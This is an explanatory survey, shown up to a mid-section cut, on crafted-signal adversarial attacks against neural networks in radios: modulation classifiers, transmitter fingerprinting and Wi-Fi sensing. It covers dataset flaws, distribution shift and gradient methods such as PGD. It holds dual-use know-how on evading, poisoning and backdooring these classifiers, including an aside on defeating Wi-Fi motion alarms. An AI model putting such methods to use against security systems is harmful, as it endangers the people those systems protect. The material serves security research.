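# Crafted-signal attacks on machine-learning-based wireless systems: how they work and how far they carry over to deployed radios

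## Learned functions in a radio and the ways to attack them

A crafted-signal attack is a radio transmission designed to make a neural network inside a wireless system produce a wrong output while ordinary communication on the same channel continues. Such attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can manipulate trained models and how others can prevent it. In the field's standard example, a classifier labels a panda a gibbon after a faint, computed pattern is added to the photograph. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) pairs this example with a radio version, in which a small addition to a received waveform makes a network name the wrong type of signal. Such an addition is a *perturbation*, a small change to a model's input that is computed to cause an error. A *crafted signal* is a transmission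 designed to produce a perturbation at the receiver.

A radio attacker usually can't directly set any of the numbers that enter the model, unlike someone editing an image file, who controls every pixel. The attacker has to influence those numbers from a distance, with a signal that passes through the air and the receiver's electronics. How hard that is depends on how the radio turns a wave into a decision.

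### From antenna to decision

A Wi-Fi access point can carry data and also run a model that detects whether somebody is moving in the room. When a laptop sends it a packet, the radio wave induces a small voltage in the antenna. Filters remove frequencies outside the channel, an amplifier strengthens what is left, and a converter measures the result millions of times a second. Each measurement yields a pair of numbers, I and Q, called an *I/Q sample*, which records the wave's amplitude (its strength) and phase (its place in its cycle). The amplitude is √(I² + Q²), and the phase is the angle of the point (I, Q) around the origin.

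The laptop encodes bits by choosing among agreed points in that plane, and the set of points is the signal's *modulation*. BPSK uses two opposite phases to carry one bit per symbol, QPSK uses four phases to carry two bits, and 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase to carry four. Noise scatters the received points around the intended ones. The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. It is expressed in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB means a factor of ten and 20 dB a factor of a hundred.

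Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G use a scheme called OFDM, which splits a channel into many narrow frequency bands, the *subcarriers*. A Wi-Fi packet opens with a *preamble*, a publicly known sequence, so the access point knows what the laptop sent and can work out how the path changed it. If X is the known value on one subcarrier and Y the value that arrived, the access point estimates the effect of the path as H = Y/X, a complex number whose size gives the change in amplitude and whose angle gives the change in phase. The estimates for all subcarriers make up the *channel state information* (CSI). An ordinary receiver uses CSI only to undo the distortion of the data that follows. A sensing model uses it as a measurement of the room, since bodies and furniture reflect the wave and a person who walks past changes H from one packet to the next. An attacker can alter the CSI by transmitting during the preamble,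 because the added signal becomes part of Y and the access point still divides by X. Nothing in the resulting CSI identifies the added signal as foreign.

Software then prepares the numbers for the model. It may cut them into windows of fixed length, scale them to a standard power or convert them into a map of energy over time and frequency. With CSI it may keep the amplitudes and drop the phases, which are unreliable because the oscillators in two radios never run at exactly the same rate. This difference, the *carrier frequency offset*, rotates the phase of the received signal over time. Each preparation step also alters whatever a distant attacker has added.

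The neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples with known answers, measures the error with a *loss function*, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. A classifier assigns a score to each possible answer, such as "empty room" or "person walking", and the system acts on the answer with the highest score. A regression model outputs quantities, such as a position in metres or a transmit power. In the example, the access point then switches on a light or raises an alarm, and how much an error matters depends on that action.

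### What the networks take in and put out

| Learned function | Input | Output | What the system does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation recognition | I/Q samples of an unknown signal | The modulation, e.g. QPSK | Chooses a demodulator, logs or tracks the signal |
| Transmitter identification | I/Q samples | The device that sent the signal | Admits or refuses the device |
| Spectrum sensing | I/Q samples or signal strength | Channel busy or free | Transmits or waits |
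| Sensing of people and positions | CSI over many packets | Activity, gesture, identity or coordinates | Raises alarms, controls devices, locates users |
| Resource allocation | CSI, user positions or traffic measurements | Powers, beams or channels for each user | Sets the base station's transmissions |
| Learned transmitter and receiver | Bits at one end, received samples at the other | A waveform at one end, recovered bits at the other | Carries the message |

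Modulation recognition is for radios that do not know in advance what they are receiving. A Wi-Fi card does not need it, because the start of each packet specifies how the rest is encoded. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, describe the typical user as an eavesdropper who finds a signal, isolates it in time and frequency, and classifies it with no synchronisation and very little prior information. The result can be used for signals intelligence or spectrum sharing, or as a step towards extracting the message. The input is a matrix with one row for I and one for Q, and it needs little pre-processing, which makes the task convenient to study. Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning*, warned that the supply of public datasets was steering research heavily towards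 modulation recognition, while other signal-classification tasks lagged behind.

Transmitter identification relies on small manufacturing imperfections that leave a device-specific trace in the waveform. Spectrum sensing lets a radio without a licence for a band find gaps in its use by the licensed, or "primary", users.

Resource allocation differs from these functions because the output is often a set of quantities, not a label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Empowered Communication Systems and Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) discusses massive MIMO, where a base station with a large array of antennas serves many users at once and a neural network divides the power among them. An attack can push the output to an infeasible allocation, one that breaks the system's own constraints. Adesina and colleagues' survey also covers neural networks that predict which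 beam a phone should use when it first contacts a base station, and ones that compress the CSI reports that phones send back.

In a fully learned link, an *autoencoder* replaces the conventional chain. Engineers train two networks together, an encoder at the transmitter and a decoder at the receiver, so that the bits coming out match the bits going in. A partly learned link keeps a standard OFDM transmitter and uses machine learning only in the detector, which recovers the bits from the received symbols. Researchers have built all the functions in the table, but Wang and colleagues noted in 2023 that 5G devices driven by machine learning were scarce enough to hold back research on attacks.

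### Crafted signals and other kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's reference terminology for the field. It sorts attacks first by whether they happen while a model is training or after deployment. Crafted-signal attacks happen after deployment and change only the model's input, not its weights. The general literature calls this an *evasion attack*. The attacker may want to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack), cause a particular wrong answer, such as 64-QAM for a 16-QAM signal (a targeted attack), or only make the model less confident.

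In image attacks, a perturbation is "small" if a person would not notice it. Nobody looks at I/Q samples, so Flowers and colleagues use two engineering measures instead. The first is the *perturbation-to-signal ratio* (PSR), the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the legitimate signal. At −10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power. The second is the bit error rate, the share of transmitted bits that the intended receiver gets wrong. A perturbation that destroys the message fails by this measure, even if it confuses the classifier.

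*Jamming* has the opposite aim. *Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (2020) describes it as interference imposed at receivers to disrupt communication, up to a complete denial of service. A jammer works by overpowering the channel, so plain noise is enough. A crafted signal depends on the exact shape of its waveform, so an experiment can distinguish the two by replacing the signal with random noise of equal power. If the noise does as much damage, the attack was jamming, however the signal was optimised. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Flowers and colleagues use "jamming signal" and "perturbation signal" interchangeably, and several papers describe attackers who use a neural network to predict when a victim will transmit and then jam those transmissions. This is still jamming, only better timed, and it may leave the victim's model intact.

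*Spoofing* imitates a legitimate signal. An attacker might copy the waveform of a licensed user so that other radios vacate the band. Sagduyu and colleagues report doing this copying with a generative adversarial network, a machine-learning method in which a generator produces false signals and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training continues until the false signals pass as real. Spoofing differs from a crafted-signal attack in that the attacker supplies the whole signal instead of modifying an existing one.

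*Poisoning* corrupts the training data. Many radios would have to retrain as their surroundings change. An attacker who transmits while a spectrum-sensing radio is collecting new examples can leave it with a badly trained model. Sagduyu and colleagues treat this as a generalisation of an older attack in which a radio reports false measurements to its partners.

A *backdoor*, also called a Trojan, requires tampering at both stages. In an example from Sagduyu and colleagues, the attacker rotates the phase of a few training samples and changes their labels. The model learns to associate that rotation with the false label and otherwise works normally. Later, the attacker transmits with the same phase rotation to get the false label. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) applies this idea to a modulation classifier, using physical triggers in its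 training set. The transmission that triggers a backdoor can look much like a crafted signal, but it works only on a model that somebody has already tampered with, whereas a crafted signal exploits a weakness that remains after training without tampering.

### Where the attacker stands

The *sender of the legitimate signal* can add a perturbation to its own waveform before transmission. The signal and perturbation then leave the antenna aligned sample for sample and travel the same path. But the intended receiver also gets the perturbation, so the sender has to keep it within what the link can tolerate. Flowers and colleagues call this "self protect", because the sender usually wants to keep someone else from classifying its signal.

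A *third-party transmitter* has its own clock and its own path to the receiver, so it cannot count on any fixed alignment between its signal and the legitimate one. Its perturbation has to work at any alignment. Often the transmitter also does not know what the other party is sending. For both reasons researchers turn to a *universal perturbation*, a single perturbation computed to work on most inputs. Flowers and colleagues considered a friendly use of such a transmitter, which they call "cover", where one well-powered unit conceals the signals of several small devices that lack the power to do it themselves. Hostile transmitters face the same physical constraints. *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) identifies the lack of synchronisation and the channel's effect on the attacker's signal as the problems peculiar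 to wireless, and presents an attack system called RAFA to deal with them.

*Software inside the network* can attack a model without transmitting a radio signal. Malware on an access point can change measurements after the radio takes them and before the model receives them. Cellular networks that use *Open RAN*, a design with open interfaces on which control applications called *xApps* can run, are open to a similar attack. A hostile application with write access to shared measurements could alter the input to a learned application.

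Whatever attacker they have in mind, experimenters very often add the perturbation directly to the model's input in software, which is called a *digital attack*. An *over-the-air test* transmits and receives the perturbation with real radios, usually *software-defined radios* (SDRs), whose waveform a program sets. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) considers both injected radio signals and malware on the device, but models both by altering the CSI digitally. It presents the result as an upper bound on the disruption, with added constraints to keep the perturbations close to what a channel and a receiver's filters would let through. However, a better search algorithm might find a more disruptive perturbation and exceed that bound. Flowers and colleagues also value direct access to the input for studying the worst case, but they call it less realistic for radio because it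 assumes that somebody has already broken into the signal-processing chain. A digital result therefore represents a malware attack fairly closely, but for a remote transmitter it shows only what would happen if the channel and hardware did not degrade the perturbation.

### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker has the target model's architecture and weights and can calculate which change to the input raises the loss fastest. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption but defend it as a way to test systems against the worst case. Adesina and colleagues point out that an over-the-air attacker must also know the channel between itself and the receiver, because the channel changes the perturbation before it arrives.

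A *black-box attack* does not require knowing the model's architecture or weights. An attacker can submit pictures to an online image classifier and read its outputs, but a radio that senses spectrum has no such interface, so the attacker has to watch its behaviour. Whether the radio transmits after a quiet interval hints at its model's output, and an overheard acknowledgement shows that a packet got through. With enough of these observations as labels, the attacker can train a *surrogate model* to imitate the target and compute a perturbation against it. The attack works only if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also misleads the real model.

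An attack designed on the attacker's own model might not work on the victim's, because the attacker records its training signals through a different channel. *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (2021) adds that the two models may also use different kinds of data, such as signal strength for the attacker's and I/Q samples for the victim's.

Papers define "black-box" differently, so the first thing to check in a claim of black-box success is whether the attacker had the victim's training data. Flowers and colleagues apply the term to an attacker who has the complete training dataset and lacks only the architecture and weights. Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for an attacker with minimal or no knowledge, and call an attacker whose data match the training distribution "grey-box". Adesina and colleagues extend "grey-box" to the channel, for an attacker who knows its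 statistics but not its exact state.

An attacker who knows which input would cause an error must also be able to deliver it. Flowers and colleagues list the hardware obstacles: filters remove the out-of-band parts of a perturbation, power amplifiers distort it, and the converter rounds it to fixed steps. Directional antennas can help the attacker by concentrating the perturbation on the classifier rather than the intended receiver.

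### When the model belongs to the eavesdropper

An attacker, meaning anyone trying to mislead the model, may simply want privacy if the model belongs to an interceptor. Flowers and colleagues call the transmitter the "adversary", but their analysis can be used to harden an eavesdropper's classifier or to help a transmitter escape it. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks*, describe a privacy scheme in which the sender alters its transmitted symbols without telling the intended receiver. The alterations have to be large enough to mislead the intruder's modulation classifier and small enough for the receiver's ordinary error correction to repair. Adesina and colleagues note that a sender may also want to preserve the shape of the signal's spectrum. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) also treats adversarial examples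 as a tool for secure communication.

People in a room with Wi-Fi have a similar interest, even if they own no device. Encryption protects the contents of packets, but the preamble is public, and any receiver in range can estimate CSI from it. The 2026 survey warns that unauthorised sensors can use other people's transmissions to infer a target's location, size, shape and movement. It adds that end-to-end encryption cannot be applied directly to sensing, because the objects being sensed are not connected to the network. In principle, a crafted signal could corrupt the CSI at the snooper's receiver without disrupting the household's own traffic. A burglar could use the same transmission against a Wi-Fi motion alarm.

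## How learned radio models lose accuracy without an attacker

A Wi-Fi motion alarm can also fail without an attacker, such as after its owner moves a sofa. The model learned from CSI measured with the sofa in its old place, and the new arrangement reflects the waves differently. A difference like this between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called a *distribution shift*. Testing the model on other examples from the same collection measures its accuracy only on signals of the same origin. An attack experiment on a real radio has to separate the errors the attacker causes from those the shift would cause anyway.

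### What changes between training and use

*Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the received samples as X = g(h(f(s))), where s is the intended waveform. The transmitter's hardware distorts s (f), the path adds reflections and noise (h), and the receiver's hardware distorts the result again (g). The neural network gets only X. If every training example came through the same path and receiver, the network can't learn from the data which features belong to the signal and which to h or g, and it may rely on any of them.

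A new location changes the channel h. On a subcarrier of frequency f, the channel is a sum over the paths the wave takes, H(f) = Σ aᵢ e^(−j2πfτᵢ), where aᵢ is the strength of path i and τᵢ is its delay. At 5 GHz the wavelength is 6 cm, so a reflection that reinforces the direct wave will oppose it if its path becomes 3 cm longer. Long reflections also make each symbol overlap the next, which spreads the grid of 16-QAM points into a cloud that resembles 64-QAM.

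The carrier frequency offset depends on the particular pair of radios. If their oscillators differ by one part in a million, the offset at 2.45 GHz is 2,450 Hz. A window of 1,024 samples at 16.667 million samples per second lasts about 61 microseconds, and in that time the received points rotate by 54°. Neighbouring QPSK phases are 90° apart, so by the end of the window each point is closer to its neighbour's original position than to its own. An ordinary Wi-Fi receiver measures the rotation from the preamble and removes it. A modulation classifier for unknown signals has no known preamble to measure, and if its training data contained no offset, it was not trained on rotating points.

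Replacing the receiver changes the signal that reaches the model, because the new amplifier distorts strong signals differently, the filters have another shape, and the converter rounds differently. A different antenna weights the incoming paths differently. With a directional antenna, even a small pointing error weakens the signal, and *Sub-6 GHz Over-the-Air AMC via Curriculum Fine-Tuned CNN-Transformers* (2026) identifies this as a loss that simulated and cabled tests leave out. Several of these conditions can change together from one day to the next, because oscillators drift with temperature and people move furniture. Interference adds a second waveform to the first, and a network trained on one signal at a time has no category for the mixture.

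### RadioML and its faults

Most of what researchers know about modulation recognition comes from a few public datasets called RadioML. O'Shea and West (2016) introduced the first in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, as a common baseline for comparing techniques quickly. GNU Radio is free software for building radios out of processing blocks. To generate the data, a GNU Radio program feeds text by Shakespeare into the digital modulators and a podcast recording into the analogue ones, passes the waveforms through a simulated channel, adds noise and cuts the result into short windows. Version 2016.10A has 220,000 windows of 128 samples, covering 11 modulations at 20 noise levels. The later 2018.01A has about 2.5 million windows of 1,024 samples, covering 24 modulations at signal-to-noise ratios from −20 to 30 dB.

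The public code behind 2016.10A contains several errors, so a network can learn the dataset perfectly and still be poorly prepared for real signals. The code was meant to simulate frequency offsets of up to 500 Hz, but the offset almost never exceeds 6 Hz. It reuses one random seed for the channel, so the simulated fading hardly changes. The analogue modulators receive only the first fraction of a second of the podcast, before anyone speaks, so they transmit little but noise. The SNR labels are also wrong. For a signal of unit power, the noise should have a standard deviation of 10^(−SNR/20), but the code uses 10^(−SNR/10). This doubles the true SNR in decibels, so a window labelled 10 dB actually has an SNR of 20 dB.

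The generating code for 2018.01A is not public, so outsiders cannot check it in the same way. Accounts of how the data was made also differ. An older download page from DeepSig, the company that distributes it, describes a mixture of simulated channels and over-the-air recordings, whereas several later papers treat the whole set as synthetic. DeepSig now offers its datasets for "historical and educational usage" and recommends that researchers make their own from real data. Researchers still train and test models on the RadioML sets, however. *HFEMCNet* (2026) evaluates a new classifier on three of them with a random split of each, and *Cross-Fitted Residual Utility for Primary-Preserving Cognitive Decision Correction in Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) trains on 176,000 windows of 2016.10A and tests on 22,000 others.

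### From RadioML to other signals

Joly, Cardoso and Gorce (2026) made the most direct recent measurement of this loss in *CorteXforge*. They trained a convolutional network on RadioML 2018.01A and tested it, unchanged, on nearly three million windows they had transmitted between software-defined radios. The new recordings covered the same 24 modulations and were made at around 2.45 GHz in a shielded room, with four radios used in turn as the receiver. Accuracy fell from 61.4% on RadioML's own test windows, averaged over all noise levels, to 23.2% on the transmitted ones. This was still above the roughly 4% expected from guessing, but the network gave many different modulations the same few labels.

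Noise does not explain the drop. On RadioML, the network's accuracy rose with the SNR and passed 90% for strong signals. On the transmitted signals, it showed no clear improvement as the SNR rose, as would be expected if the network relied on the wrong features.

Modulation classifiers can lose accuracy even when no signal is sent over the air. In *On Deep Learning Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Raw I/Q Data*, Snoap, Popescu and Spooner (2023) trained two networks on RadioML 2018.01A and tested them on an independently simulated dataset of 112,000 longer signals, which they cut into windows of RadioML's length. Accuracy stayed near 0.2 at every SNR, barely above the 0.17 expected from guessing among the six modulations the datasets share. They concluded that the networks had learned peculiarities of the training dataset instead of the features that distinguish the modulations.

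Accuracy was higher in the reverse direction. Networks trained on the independent dataset and tested on RadioML levelled off at accuracies of 0.5 and 0.6 once the SNR passed roughly 0 dB. This is probably because symbol rate, frequency offset, pulse shape and signal power varied more widely in the independent dataset, although the experiment did not vary these factors one by one.

In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) sent strong RadioML signals between two radios 4 feet apart, with a cable synchronising the clocks, and accuracy fell by only 5.4%. The conditions were gentle, so this is close to the smallest drop a real channel can cause. Still, accuracy fell far less when the same waveforms were sent over the air than when new waveforms came from a different simulator. Much of the drop in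 CorteXforge may therefore come from differences in how the two sets of signals were built, such as symbol rates and filters, and less from the radio channel. Replaying RadioML's windows through the same shielded room would show how much of the drop the channel causes.

Comparisons between datasets can also be misleading because they don't all define SNR the same way. Snoap and colleagues point out that RadioML 2018.01A counts all the noise within the sampled bandwidth, while their second dataset counts only the noise inside the signal's own band. For the same signals, the two definitions differ by about 8 dB. Joly and colleagues also use the in-band definition for their transmissions, so 10 dB on their curve is not the same condition as 10 dB on RadioML's.

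### Identifying a transmitter with another receiver

Transmitter identification is more exposed to these changes because the feature it needs is faint. Unlike a modulation, which is a deliberate pattern, a device's fingerprint consists of small accidental distortions (f in the formula above). The receiver adds distortions of the same kind, often of similar size. Pan and colleagues note that most studies train and test on one receiver, which lets a network treat that receiver's traits as part of each fingerprint. If someone later replaces the receiver, the fingerprints no longer match.

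The paper's remedy first corrects for the channel, then trains the network to keep two separate descriptions of each signal, one of the transmitter and one of the receiver. An auxiliary classifier is trained to identify the receiver from the transmitter's description, and the network is penalised when the classifier succeeds. The "adversarial training" in the paper's title refers to training these two parts of the model against each other, not to training on an attacker's perturbations. On public Wi-Fi datasets recorded with several receivers, the paper reports that the method consistently beat earlier ones on receivers not used in training. That comparison ranks the methods after the change of receiver but does not measure how much accuracy the change removes.

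Calibration is another remedy. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) fits a small extra network to each new receiver, using transmissions from a single known device, and reports more than 90% accuracy at an SNR of 24 dB. But all twelve transmitters and three receivers were simulated, and 24 dB is a high SNR. *CrossRF* (2025) cites earlier work in which aligning the data from different receivers improved accuracy by 7–15% over conventional methods. Alignment needs recordings from the new receiver, which a network operator has only after installing it.

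*TrustAgent-RFF* (2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and estimates how far to trust each answer. The estimate can't restore a lost fingerprint, but an access system could use it to require a password when the radio evidence is poor. That may be the better use of a model whose errors depend on the weather and the hardware.

### Wi-Fi sensing in another room

In Wi-Fi sensing, the model is supposed to measure the path h, so engineers cannot remove it as they would for the other two tasks. A person walking through a room changes some of the paths in the sum for H, but the walls and furniture determine the rest. A receiver can separate two paths by their delay only if their lengths differ by roughly the speed of light divided by the bandwidth, which is 15 m for a 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel. In an ordinary room, the difference is smaller than that, so the receiver records the reflections from the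 person and the wall as one number. If engineers move the model to another room, the same walk produces a different CSI sequence.

A change of person has subtler effects. Two people who perform the same gesture differ in size, speed and position, and the model may have learned one person's version of it. A model that recognises identities cannot identify a new person until somebody enrols them. Changing the device can alter the dimensions of the input, because CSI is an array with one entry for each combination of receiving antenna, transmitting antenna and subcarrier. Even when the dimensions match, another chip has its own gain control and phase errors, and *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* notes that CSI needs careful calibration for this reason. It also points out that each CSI recording contains many numbers, but the datasets are small because people have to walk, sit and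 fall in front of a receiver to produce them.

A test of transfer has to keep all data from some rooms, people or devices out of training, and it has to test each of these separately, because a model tested on new people in a familiar room may still be relying on the room. *Integrated Radio Sensing Capabilities for 6G Networks* (Shatov, Schieler and colleagues, 2026) lists the scarcity of labelled over-the-air data and the need to generalise to unseen environments among the common challenges for learned radio sensing, whether it observes objects or the spectrum.

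### Test scores from a single recording session

Many published accuracies were measured without any of these shifts because the training and test examples came from the same session. Suppose a researcher records CSI while someone walks about, cuts the recording into windows that each overlap the next by half, and randomly assigns 80% of the windows to training and 20% to testing. A typical test window overlaps two others, and the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The network can do well by memorizing near-copies of the test examples. Machine-learning researchers call this *data leakage*.

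Removing the overlap helps only partly, because windows from the same session still share the same furniture layout, receiver temperature and gain setting. The problem is worst when each label has its own session. If a researcher records Alice in the morning and Bob in the afternoon, a network that can distinguish the morning recordings from the afternoon ones will appear to recognise the two people.

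Simulated data can also leak between training and test sets. The code for RadioML 2016.10A reuses its channel seed, so a random split puts windows that passed through nearly the same simulated path in both sets. Snoap and colleagues cut each signal in their second dataset into 32 windows before dividing the data, and they do not report whether all 32 went into the same set. If some signals had windows in both sets, the scores for training and testing within that dataset are too high. Scores for training on one dataset and testing on the other would be unaffected, since no signal appears in both datasets.

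Splitting the data by source prevents this leakage. When Joly and colleagues retrained their network, they used one of their four receivers only for testing. They note that all four stood in the same controlled room, so the split tests a new receiver but not a new environment. Researchers can also leak information by choosing a model's settings based on its test score. *Cross-Fitted Residual Utility* avoids this on another simulated dataset, HisarMod2019.1, by setting aside 78,000 training records for those choices instead of using the official test records.

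Leakage also affects attacks. If an attacker's surrogate model is trained on one half of a recording session and the target on the other, the two models will share quirks from that session. A perturbation that exploits those quirks may transfer to the target more easily than it would to a model trained on other recordings.

### What retraining and augmentation recover

Retraining on a small number of real signals can recover some of the lost accuracy. Joly and colleagues took the network that had scored 23.2% and continued training it on between 0.1% and 100% of their over-the-air training data. At every amount, it matched or beat a network trained without RadioML's synthetic data, and its advantage was clearest when real data were scarce. If the four receivers recorded similar amounts, the smallest portion was about 1,900 windows, or about 80 per modulation. Synthetic data are therefore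 useful for initial training, although they are a poor substitute for real data. But the retrained network was tested in the same room where its new data were recorded, with almost no outside interference or movement, so the gain may not hold on an open street.

*Augmentation* adds variety to the training data without new recordings. A program alters the examples in ways that should not change the right answer, such as adding noise or rotating all the I/Q points by a random angle. A QPSK signal remains QPSK after a rotation, so the network learns to ignore the angle. Sandler and colleagues found random rotation particularly crucial for classifying signals received over the air. Augmentation works only for changes that the engineer has thought of and can imitate. An engineer can easily imitate a fixed rotation, but not the distortion of an unknown amplifier or the effect of an unknown flat's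 layout.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

All the losses so far are averages. If Q is the distribution of signals in the new setting, the accuracy under natural variation is the probability that the model f gives the right label y to an input x drawn from Q:

A(natural) = P[f(x) = y].

Worst-case robustness puts a harder condition on each input. The model must give the right answer for every perturbation δ up to a permitted size ε:

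A(worst) = P[f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε].

Moving a radio to a new room changes its signals in ways that don't depend on the model's weaknesses, but an attacker looks for the perturbation that exploits them. On the same inputs, worst-case accuracy can't exceed the average accuracy under random perturbations that respect the same limit, because the random ones are among those that the model must withstand. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee high worst-case accuracy, because a model can tolerate almost all random perturbations of a given size while failing on a few special ones.

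Sandler and colleagues found in software that random noise had minimal effect on a classifier, while their crafted perturbations of the same magnitude badly misled it. A high score in noisy conditions is therefore poor evidence of resistance to attack. A model that resists small perturbations may still fail in a new room, since moving to another room usually changes the input by far more than ε.

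The two kinds of failure might have a common cause. If a network relies on accidental features of its training data, as Snoap and colleagues concluded, those features can disappear in a new setting, and an attacker might be able to forge them. This is plausible, but testing it would require measuring the same networks under both a natural shift and an attack, before and after a change in training. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* covers the attack half of that comparison, for five model designs on four datasets. The simpler designs withstood attacks better than the high-capacity ones, so engineers who choose a larger model for its accuracy may be giving up robustness. The simpler designs won't necessarily cope better with a new room, though. Adversarial training, which adds crafted perturbations to the training data, targets the worst case and won't necessarily help with a new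 room either.

The baseline for an over-the-air attack is the model's accuracy on clean signals sent through the same radios in the same place. The network in CorteXforge lost 38 percentage points of accuracy with no attacker present. If someone had transmitted a crafted signal during that test and compared the result with the RadioML score, the attack would have seemed to cause that loss even if it had no effect.

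## How a misleading signal is computed

To exploit a model's low worst-case accuracy, an attacker must find one of the rare perturbations that mislead it. The usual methods treat this search as an optimisation problem and solve it approximately, using the same calculus engineers use to train the network.

### The attacker's problem

Let x be the model's input, y the right answer and L(f(x), y) the loss, which is large when the output of the model f is far from y. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

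maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ measures the perturbation's size and ε is the limit on it. In a targeted attack, the attacker puts the desired wrong answer in place of y and minimises the loss. Liu and colleagues use the maximising form, which also suits regression models, where there is no label to change and the attacker simply wants a large error.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) start from the reverse problem and look for the smallest δ that changes the label. They measure size by ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared elements. This is the natural choice for radio because its square is the perturbation's energy, so limiting ‖δ‖₂ limits transmitted power.

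### Following the gradient

Training changes the weights to lower the loss. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss changes with each number in the input x. One backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives, which together form the gradient ∇ₓL.

The *fast gradient method* takes a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the version for a limit on the largest element:

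δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The sign version changes every number in the input by exactly ε, up or down. If the limit is on energy, the attacker instead scales the gradient to length ε, keeping its proportions: δ = ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂. For an input of two numbers with gradient (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the sign version gives (0.1, −0.1) and the energy version gives (0.06, −0.08).

A full-length step can be longer than necessary, so Sadeghi and Larsson compute a step towards each possible wrong label and find the shortest length that changes the model's answer. They do this by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths. They keep the smallest of the resulting perturbations.

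The gradient is accurate only near the point where the attacker calculated it. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

δ ← Π(δ + α · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂).

Here α is the step length, and Π is a projection that brings δ back inside the limit. For an energy limit, the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer than that. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on a network that identifies ten transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors. In a digital, white-box test at equal power, the single step caused errors on 87.2% of packets and PGD on 96.2%.

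PGD doesn't necessarily find the worst case either. Sandler and colleagues also computed one perturbation for each modulation, to be added to every signal of that type. At small sizes, these shared perturbations did more damage than the ones PGD computed separately for each signal. PGD could have produced the shared perturbations too, so its search must have stopped at weaker ones.

### Why alignment beats noise

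A linear classifier shows why a faint crafted signal can cause a misclassification when noise does not. Suppose the input has 1,024 I/Q pairs, or n = 2,048 numbers, and the model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The output is "QPSK" if the score is positive and "BPSK" if it is negative. For simplicity, let every weight be +1 or −1.

If the attacker changes every number by 0.01 and gives each change the same sign as its weight, the contributions all add up and the score moves by 2,048 × 0.01 = 20.48. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by √2,048 × 0.01 = 0.45. The two perturbations have equal energy, but the aligned one moves the score about 45 times as far.

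The same ratio holds for any weights w. An aligned perturbation of length ε changes the score by ε‖w‖₂, while one in a random direction changes it by an amount with standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√n. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so noise needs n = 2,048 times the power to have the same typical effect. The attacker's advantage is therefore 10 log₁₀ 2,048, or about 33 dB.

Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argued that image classifiers are vulnerable because many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. Their linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, and the sign method raised it to 99%.

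The advantage of a crafted perturbation over random noise is smaller if the noise only has to succeed occasionally. A random draw exceeds 2.3 standard deviations in one direction about 1% of the time, so noise with 45/2.3, or roughly 19, times the amplitude of the crafted perturbation would fool the linear model at that rate. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) similarly reports that, at a tolerance of 1%, a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs is at least 15 times as robust to random noise as to a crafted perturbation.

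Neural networks are not linear, so the best direction changes as the input moves. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √n relation still holds approximately if the boundary between two labels is flat enough near the input. Their measurements on several image networks fit the theory well. The theorem does not cover strongly curved boundaries, which noise may reach sooner.

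Attackers also rarely control all 2,048 numbers independently. Fawzi and colleagues showed that an attacker confined to m randomly chosen dimensions out of n needs about √(n/m) times the amplitude. An attacker with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs ten times the amplitude, which takes up 20 of the 33 dB. A receiver's filter also limits the directions an attacker can use, although the ones it removes are not random.

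The channel can also misalign the perturbation by rotating its phase. If the phase differs from what the attacker planned by an angle φ, the shift in a linear score is multiplied by cos φ. A difference of 60° halves the shift, 90° removes it, and 180° reverses it.

### One perturbation for many inputs

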